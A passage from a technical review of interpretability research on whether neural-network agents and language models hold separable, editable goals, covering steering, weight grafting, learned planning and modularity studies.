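where the *p*s are the probabilities that the agent gives to the *n* moves on the shortest route to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities for one step, and the chance of walking straight to the target is much lower. An agent that gave every correct move a probability of 0.647 would have a 1.3% chance of making ten correct moves in a row, though it might still arrive after some detours. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues had not found.

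Squares far from the route between the agent's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner were harder to target. The edit made the agent more likely to head for these squares, but it was less likely to go there in the first place. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes, an edit to all 11 channels would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. The edit only partly explains this, because real cheese also attracts this agent less when the cheese is far from the top-right corner. The agent's map can mark any square as the location of the cheese, but how strongly the agent responds depends on the square.

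### Believing and wanting

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". The experiments support this description if "goal" means the place where the agent is currently heading. Several channels carry this information, other parts of the network carry it too, and changing it often changes where the agent goes. But the channels may encode only where the cheese is, not that the agent wants it. Changing them could then redirect the agent without changing what it wants, just as a person who hears that the cheese has moved will walk somewhere else without wanting anything new.

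Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by recording the agent's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting those from the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector throughout an episode made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. This suggests that the vector controls whether the agent detects cheese in a particular place, rather than how much it wants cheese. Adding to the agent's desire would probably make it keener, whereas an agent that already detects the cheese gains nothing from a stronger signal. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. In most of the mazes that the researchers examined closely, subtracting the vector had much the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few the agent behaved differently.

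They made a second vector from two versions of a maze, one with a path reaching further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the agent away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This is better evidence of separate influences on the agent than of a single replaceable goal.

The original write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation. A reader asked why, since the channel might simply be a belief about the cheese. One of the researchers answered that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a place, normally the location of the cheese. On this view, any motivation consists of parts that look like mere information on their own. Another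 argument was that later layers seem to use the channels differently. Edits to channels 55 and 88 had similar effects, but an edit to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger its own kind of cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for retargeting. Editing an agent's belief can only give it goals that the belief can represent. For example, an edit to channel 55 can mark a square, but it cannot make the agent avoid cheese or visit every dead end. The reader added that changing a much smarter agent's beliefs would not be a reliable way to make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket, and the researcher agreed.

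### From a target to a move

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network closer to its output. In the last convolutional layer, many channels no longer resemble maps and instead correspond to moves, such as "go up" or "go right".

At forks where the "go right" channel was highly active, the agent went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the region used in training. Going right led to the cheese when it was in that region, but in only about a third of the mazes when it was elsewhere. In the rest, going right led to the top-right corner. The later layers used the signal as they had in training, but it no longer reliably indicated the way to the cheese when the cheese was outside the training region.

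The researcher then set the "go up" channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel affects the agent's movements, but it is weak evidence that the agent's goal changed. An agent rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner, so weakening any tendency to go up should help. The same edit would probably hurt if the cheese were above the agent.

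The two studies suggest that the network's goal is easier to distinguish from its skill in the middle layers than near the output. Channels in the middle layers mark a target that an edit can move. Near the output, a "go up" signal, like a stored Q-value, already combines the target with how to reach it.

### Goals that probes could not find

A maze has only one kind of target, but *Searching for Goals*, a 2025 study, tried to retarget an agent with a wider range of activities. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which it gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. It is a model-free agent built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has about 5 million parameters and was trained for a billion steps.

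The researcher first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the agent's raw observations. For example, an agent with wood in its inventory and a crafting table beside it will probably make something, and a probe can predict that without access to the agent's goals. Steering the agent along the probes' directions also failed to make it pursue other goals.

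The researcher concluded that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The failure to steer the agent supports this, but the probe results alone do not, because a network may well store a goal that an observer could also infer from the situation. Similar methods have worked elsewhere. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using probe directions to make an agent form and carry out different plans in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

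### Grafting weights

The Craftax researcher had more success with weights, using a method adapted from work on locating skills in language models. It had three steps:

1. Train the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, while penalising large changes to its weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most and copy only those into the original agent.
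3. Measure how well the original agent now does under the new reward.

The researcher tried twelve rewards, for hunting four kinds of creature, gathering four materials, making torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the fully fine-tuned agent into the original was enough for the original to perform as well. Some of these tasks take several steps, such as making a torch, which requires the agent to collect wood and coal and take them to a crafting table. The few copied weights can hardly have contained all of that skill, so most of it must have come from the rest of the network.

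Different goals also involved partly different weights. When the researcher fine-tuned the agent for the same reward in five different sets of game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time, which would almost never happen by chance. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, as one would expect if both tasks use the same fighting skills. When the researcher grafted the weights for two rewards at once, averaging any that had changed for both, the agent usually pursued both rewards.

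This is some of the best evidence for structural separability in a trained agent. But the penalty on weight changes made fine-tuning more likely to concentrate its effects in a few weights, so the method caused part of the sparsity. Combining two grafts is also a weaker test than Abel and Ho's test of combining goals before planning, because an agent that attacked any cow and mined any coal it came across would succeed at both tasks without planning a route that served both.

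In the researcher's interpretation, the agent seems to have reflexes tied to particular goals, and a graft may simply strengthen some of them, much as a shard might become more active. The researcher found no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected to a new goal, or of a common set of weights that could specify any goal. All twelve rewards were for things the agent had already practised or had a use for in the ordinary game, such as placing stone on water to get around, so nobody tested a goal it had no reason to pursue there. The researcher suggests that this limit may matter less for agents built on language models, which may have learned about almost any goal from text.

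### Changing the route but not the destination

Each graft required 50 million steps of further training. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) developed a method that needs less computation and doesn't change the weights. Their simplest test used a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the same target. They trained an agent to reach the target with no preference between the routes, then tried to make it prefer one of them.

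A common way to steer a network fails here. The method averages the network's activations over examples of the desired behaviour, subtracts the average for the undesired behaviour, and adds the difference to later activations. At the fork, the agent's observation is the same whichever way it is about to go, so its activations are the same and their difference is zero. The activations differ only once the agent is on one route or the other, so the steering vector reflects where the agent went and doesn't help change its choice at the fork.

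Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which change in the activations would make each action more likely, and weighted it by how well things turned out:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ log π(a | o)

*G* is the return after the agent takes action *a* on observation *o*, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average return. The gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the change in activations that raises the probability of that action fastest. Successful runs along the upper route scored +1 and successful runs along the lower route scored −1, to favour the upper route. Both kinds of run push the vector *v* the same way, because the first makes the upper turn more likely and the second makes the lower turn less likely. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations steers the agent, and removing it restores the old behaviour.

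| Method | Chance of upper route when steered up | Chance of lower route when steered down | Path length when steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Difference of averages | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

Policy gradient steering worked almost as well as fine-tuning, although it stored a vector of 32 numbers where fine-tuning stored 484, and the agent's paths became only 4% longer. The agent's preference between routes was easy to change without much loss of skill. But the agent had already learned both routes, and its destination stayed the same, so the vector may only have switched it between two memorised routes.

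They also steered a chess network that predicts the moves of human players rated about 1500. They made one vector for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. Each vector alone raised the typical probability of the correct move in puzzles for its tactic by a factor of about 1.5. With all three active, the factor was about 2.2.

The vectors clearly worked together, but they may not represent three separate goals. Poupart and colleagues limited the effect of each one on the network's move probabilities to a KL divergence of about 0.1, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a vector's strength, so three unrelated vectors applied together should produce about 0.3 and three identical ones about 0.9. The measured total was 0.69, which suggests the vectors had a good deal in common. They might partly share a general tendency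 to look for tactical moves.

Steering was less reliable in simulated football. One vector made a team that seldom passed complete about 30 passes per match instead of 6, and it worked against several opponents. But when Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passing in a team that attacked down the wings, using a vector based on that team's own matches, its passes fell from 70 to 28. Another project, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), trained a second controller to choose a new edit at every step, because the useful edit depended on the state of the robots and their surroundings. If a frozen policy needs a skilled controller to steer it, some of the skill in the resulting behaviour may come from the controller.

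### Successful edits and natural ones

Poupart and colleagues warn that a vector's effect on behaviour does not establish what the vector means. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering in two cases with the changes that occur naturally when a language model switches tasks. Steering vectors the size of a typical natural change did very little, and the ones that worked were 77 and 26 times as large. An edit can therefore force the right output without recreating the state that the model normally uses.

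The same could be true of the +5.5 edit in the maze agent, since Mini and colleagues chose its size by trying different values on one maze. Their swaps between mazes are better evidence about how the network normally works, because the swapped activations came from the network itself.

Robots that take written instructions are a useful comparison because their goal enters at a known point. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and an instruction. In simulation, the robot had to pick up one of two black bowls, such as the one on the stove, and put it on a plate. They left the instruction unchanged but replaced the model's internal features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". The robot then took the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 attempts, the same success rate as when the instruction named the cabinet.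 Replacing random features never had this effect.

Finding the right features took some trial and error. In the opposite direction, the same method worked in only 8 of 20 attempts, but a larger set of features worked every time. Replacing all the activations for the word was simpler and worked in 10 of 10 attempts in both directions.

The effect of an edit also depended on the layer where it was made. The layers that process the instruction and images are numbered 0 to 17. Edits to the goal word could change an object's location up to layer 6, but could change which object the robot picked up only up to layer 2. Replacing the activations for the whole instruction and the camera images worked up to layer 13. Information about the goal apparently spreads from the word to the rest of the network's activations, so even a goal with its own input becomes harder to isolate in later layers. Here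 too, the edit changes what the robot is told to do but doesn't change its tendency to follow instructions.

### Cost, skill and range

| Study | Change and its cost | Skill retained | Range of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini and colleagues | 1 or 11 activations, found by inspecting 128 channels | Partial, and less than when the real cheese moves | Squares in a maze, mostly near the usual route |
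| *Searching for Goals* | 500 to 50,000 weights, after 50 million steps of training per goal | As much as in the fully fine-tuned agent | Twelve rewards for familiar activities |
| Poupart and colleagues, route test | 32 numbers, from 20 trial runs | Paths 4% longer | Two routes to one target |
| Perales Valdes and Garg | Activations for one word, copied from another instruction | Up to full success | Tasks the robot already performed on request |

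The edits that took the least compute could give the agent only a narrow range of goals. The Craftax grafts produced the widest range of activities, but finding each graft took a twentieth as much training as the original agent had needed. None of the studies compared the edited agent with one trained from scratch for the new goal, so it is hard to say how much skill the edits preserved.

In every case, the new goal was also close to something the agent had already learned to do. We would expect these results if agents contain targets that an edit can move or reflexes that it can strengthen. They do not show that any of these agents has a component that can be set to an arbitrary goal. A harder test would be to make the maze agent stay as far from the cheese as possible. The agent would need the same knowledge of walls and corridors, but marking a different square as the location of the cheese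 would not be enough.

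## Do trained networks search for ways to reach a goal?

If an agent works out where different routes lead and picks the best one, it must rank the results, and someone could try to change that ranking, which an agent that only recalls which move suits each situation doesn't have. Studies of the maze and Craftax agents found no clear sign that either compares possible futures. Other networks do something similar, including some that learned to plan without a built-in planner.

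### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays this game in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They guessed that it would plan square by square, so for each square they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

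Linear probes read both answers far more accurately from the agent's activations than from the picture of the level, a comparison that the Craftax probes had failed. Together, the answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and during these passes the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

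The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At each step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the first square of the long route, they also added the probe's direction for moving along that route, until the agent made that move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

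| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions sometimes worked too, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent abandon it. But the probes' directions worked much more often, and the plans decoded by the probes afterwards had changed to match. This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. But the agent still pushed all four boxes onto the targets in every successful run, so the result doesn't show that anyone can change the goal of those plans.

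### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of the same design. The agent's layers have 96 map-like channels in total. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

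The network builds its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Input kernels detect boxes and targets, and start short stretches of path beside them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each stretch a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
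4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers beside a wall positive instead of negative, and the agent's planned route went through the wall. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. Memorised responses would be very unlikely to work on a grid so much larger. The agent has learned a fairly general way to find routes for boxes.

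### Where the goal is

Several of the agent's channels mark the positions of the targets, and the input kernels start backward paths there. If the targets are somewhere else in the next level, the agent plans routes to them without retraining. It is much more flexible in this respect than the corridor agent, whose stored values all pointed towards the old reward. But the rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the weights of the input kernels, and the agent has no input for specifying a different rule.

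Suppose someone wanted the agent to push boxes into corners. The extension kernels would still be useful, and it might be enough to rewire the input kernels, so that paths start from corners, and the signals that stop a path when it reaches a target. Neither team tried this. It would be harder to make the agent keep the boxes as far apart as possible. The best place for each box would depend on where the others are, so a backward path would have no fixed square to start from.

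Even the agent's preference for short routes is hard to isolate. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels do not record a route's length. A developer therefore could not make the agent prefer long routes by flipping the sign of one number. The agent chooses short routes because the stretches from the box and the target meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

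They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser whose learned values differ harmlessly from its training reward. That is reasonable if a planner with a consistent aim counts as a mesa-optimiser. However, Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and this agent's objective is spread over the kernels that start paths, stop them and choose between them. The agent does search, but only for routes from boxes to targets, whereas Wentworth's general-purpose search would take an arbitrary goal.

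A network can also have replaceable goals without searching, as the forward-backward agents do. Search is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's goals to be replaceable.

### Arithmetic by narrow rules

Some skills involve no search. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces how four language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 when they must give the answer immediately. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers did most of the calculation, and most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to different properties, such as whether the first number was even. Each rule made the right answer more likely, and together they usually produced it. Switching off all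 the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%.

They called this a "bag of heuristics", and people often take it as evidence that networks are collections of special cases. Later work found more structure. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), interventions on a wide range of models provide evidence that different groups of neurons produce different digits of an answer. The paper also cites work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. These findings may be compatible with a bag of heuristics, since the neurons that produce the last digit could follow narrow rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified explanation as still missing.

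But even if a network did arithmetic using only narrow rules, this would be weak evidence that its goals and capabilities are entangled. Rules like "an even number minus an even number is even" are about which answers are correct, and they hold whatever the goal. A correct answer is as useful for committing tax fraud as for detecting it. A heuristic ties a skill to a goal when it is about what to do. For example, "don't give up your queen" is good advice only for someone trying to win at chess.

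### Planning in language models

Some language models prepare for words well beyond the next one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku was preparing "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the second line. When they changed the planned word, the words leading up to it changed too.

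In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes what comes before. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already represent "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". Only the largest model did this reliably, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In couplets, the larger models often switched to a new rhyme when the researchers steered them towards it, but the rest of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had.

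Findings from other studies differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering changed both the planned word and the words before it across 23 open-weight models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. But overwriting those activations changed the rhyme in only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded up to 63% of the time. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line.

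A planned rhyme is a small, temporary goal that researchers can replace. Replacing "rabbit" changes how the line ends but not the model's tendency to complete the couplet. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models used different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for rhyming, and concluded that planning abilities develop piecemeal, starting with those that most improve a model's predictions. A single search process that accepted any target would probably use the same mechanism for both tasks. These models seem to have acquired several small planning mechanisms instead, though larger models may be more unified.

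Some planning tasks allow any target. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a list of connections that formed a star with several arms of equal length. The models had to name the first step from the centre towards a given endpoint without writing out any reasoning. A small network trained from scratch appeared to do this by tracing the path back from the endpoint. Because the endpoint is part of the input, changing it immediately redirects the search.

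Such searches were short, however. When the researchers fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, on problems of a single depth, none learned to search if that depth was more than five steps. The best model trained on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, but it managed seven steps after seeing a few examples. Models trained to write out the steps solved 20-step problems. Xu and colleagues see the short range mainly as a limit on what models discover when they are trained on problems of one depth and rewarded only for the final answer. In earlier work, small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when trained on a mix of easy and hard problems.

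### Look-ahead and caution in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a conventional search program that checks the suggestions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program to test whether the network looks ahead by itself, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In each puzzle, they overwrote the network's activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position.

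The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Overwriting the network's information about that square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. A probe identified the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues showed look-ahead along only one line of play, and they chose positions that were hard to judge at a glance.

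Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network considers more than one line of play and looks up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line, the network often chose the other. But the mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. One component that carries information from later moves back to the first mattered much more when the opponent would capture the piece that had just moved than in other positions. This looks more like a set of look-ahead methods for situations that often arise in chess than a general search procedure.

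The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off its preferred move after every layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which that move was right at an intermediate layer but wrong at the end. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles. Most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97% of cases, its own estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the one it played.

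Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had apparently got wrong by playing safe. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that had not been solved at any layer before, so steering did more than recover answers that some layer had already found.

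Caution is better described as a rule of thumb than as a second goal that competes with winning. It usually helps to win, but the network also applies it where it doesn't help. Nothing in training rewarded caution for its own sake. The network learned to imitate the results of a search program, and when the researchers ran that program on the dropped puzzles, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. This kind of heuristic ties a skill to a goal, because if someone found whatever the look-ahead aims at and replaced it, the last layers would still push the network towards moves that are safe by the standards of ordinary chess.

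The complete engine has a milder form of the same problem. Given enough time, its search program finds the moves that the network dropped, but it would find them sooner if it took its suggestions from the second-to-last layer. In ordinary puzzles, though, the last layer helps. The network's habits therefore speed up the search where they suit the position and slow it down where they don't, even though the goal is still to win. With a new goal, they would probably mislead the search much more often, as Stockfish's shortcuts do in the pawn example.

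## Do networks divide into modules without being made to?

A network's goal and skills can be stored in separate sets of weights only if the network has distinct parts, which researchers call modules. A structural module is a group of neurons connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part that does one job, so removing it ruins only that job.

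In machines that people design, structure and function usually match. A car's radio has few connections to its brakes, and the brakes still work if someone pulls the radio out. In trained networks, structure and function may not match. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) reports that dividing small artificial networks structurally did not in general make their parts specialise. Functions can also be separate where the structure is not. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out that neurons can act as mere wires, while the weights do the computing. Two functions might then use different weights but share the same neurons, and a map of connected neurons would show them as one module.

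### Clusters of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into 12 clusters, and they scored the result by its normalised cut:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (connection strength leaving the cluster / total connection strength of its neurons)

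The score adds up the fraction of each cluster's connection strength that leads outside the cluster, so a lower score means a more modular network. Small networks with random weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it.

Most trained networks scored lower than random ones, meaning they were more clusterable, but a few large weights can produce clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and compared the trained network with its shuffled copies. Six large classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Many smaller networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, or pruning, which deletes most of the weights.

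A network can be more modular than a shuffled copy of itself and still not be very modular. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Filan has also told other researchers that a rerun with a different measure found no more modularity than expected by chance. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha and colleagues found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and had to add a penalty during training to get separate clusters.

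*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such clusters do distinct jobs by removing them one at a time and comparing the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually many clusters were very important, but the typical cluster often was not. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, removing a cluster reduced accuracy more on average than removing a random group, while in ResNet18 it reduced accuracy slightly less.

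Hod and colleagues also found that a single image could often strongly excite a whole cluster, which suggests that the cluster's neurons respond to related visual features. But the clusters did not specialise in kinds of object. Removing a cluster usually spread the damage more evenly across the categories than removing random neurons did.

### Which weights does a task need?

Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules by freezing a trained network's weights and training a mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one task while keeping as few weights as possible, so the surviving weights were roughly the ones needed for that task.

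One network had to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, dropping any hundreds from the answers. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The network could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both pairs, and the researchers gave it one pair at a time to make this possible.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
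| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues found that a network trained to add two pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs, learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. They suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs to the same place in the same format, using only ordinary weights. When a network had to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. Sharing seemed to depend more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation.

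This duplication counts against Wentworth's expectation that networks will develop one general-purpose search and use it for many problems. A network that learns addition twice might also learn route-finding separately for each thing it seeks. But these networks were small, and reusing weights would have helped them little. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of image tasks, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of spare ones.

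They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered almost only for one category. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a classifier tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues' clusters did not specialise by category, perhaps because they grouped whole neurons, while the masks selected individual weights.

### Small changes that use large networks

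A similar method can locate what a language model learns in fine-tuning. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then searched for a small set of weights to copy into the original model:

grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × original weights

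Here γ is 1 for each copied weight and 0 for every other. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the total, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The 95% figure slightly overstates how much was recovered, because guessing already gets many answers right. On a task with two possible answers, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted model 84.7%, so the grafted model kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

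When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together, the important weights for different tasks barely overlapped. Grafting the weights for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks and related ones, but helped little on others. But when they trained on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they found no small graft that worked well unless they penalised changes to the weights, as the Craftax researcher also did. Training on all eight tasks with AdamW produced localised weights without the penalty.

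As with the Craftax grafts, most of the skill was outside the copied weights. When the researchers set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even when they kept 90% of its weights. The graft seems to apply the original model's ability to understand a review to a particular task. This is closer to a division between goal and capability than a division between two skills would be. But a graft could also supply a missing piece of skill, such as a better way to combine evidence from two sentences, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

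### Experts that are not specialists in a subject

Many large language models now have structural modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each word or word fragment. Designers build the experts into the model, but training determines what each one does.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts, based on the passages where each contributed most.

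| Expert's specialty | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological suffixes | The next piece of a rare technical term |
| Words such as "and" and "or" | Likely continuations of a phrase |
| Patent and legal documents | Terms such as "patents" and "inventor" |
| The typesetting language LaTeX | Closing brackets |

They then wrote sentences to test the descriptions of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert being tested was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. The router left it out about 80% of the time on sentences meant for other experts. This is good evidence that the descriptions predict when an expert contributes, but they did not remove experts to see whether other abilities survived.

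Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow operations rather than broad subjects. They argue this partly because late experts look more specialised when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 groups than into 10, but that comparison is weak because finer groups almost always make two distributions of words look more different. The descriptions of individual experts are better evidence, although the patent expert is close to a subject specialist. Some experts specialise by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56% of the experts in one Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

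Specialisation by subject is easier to see in individual neurons than in whole experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by their contribution to texts on subjects such as medicine and mathematics. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same subject and format, but by only 15% to 24% between samples from different categories. Random sets would overlap by about 6%. The specialised neurons were spread over experts that also served other subjects, so the experts did not correspond to separate functions.

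The important neurons also depended on the task. Within the same subject, the neurons important for multiple-choice questions and those important for open-ended writing overlapped by only about 35%. Task format is not a goal, but the finding shows that even neurons chosen for their role in a subject cannot be assumed to store knowledge that is equally useful for any task.

### When modules form

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals vary but share subproblems. In one simulation, they evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a pixel grid. The goal alternated between detecting a pattern on both sides and detecting one on either side, so the networks had to recognise the same patterns each time but combine the results differently. The networks evolved a module for each side and could switch goals with a few changes to the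 connections between them. Under a fixed goal, they usually did not become modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a simpler mathematical model to explain this effect and why such varying goals can also speed up evolution.

The theory fits the agents that received a goal as input, because their goals also kept changing during training. But researchers who tried to reproduce the pattern-recognition result did not get the effect as described. They also worried that a network trained on a few alternating goals might adapt to those particular switches, and suggested using a large set of random goals instead.

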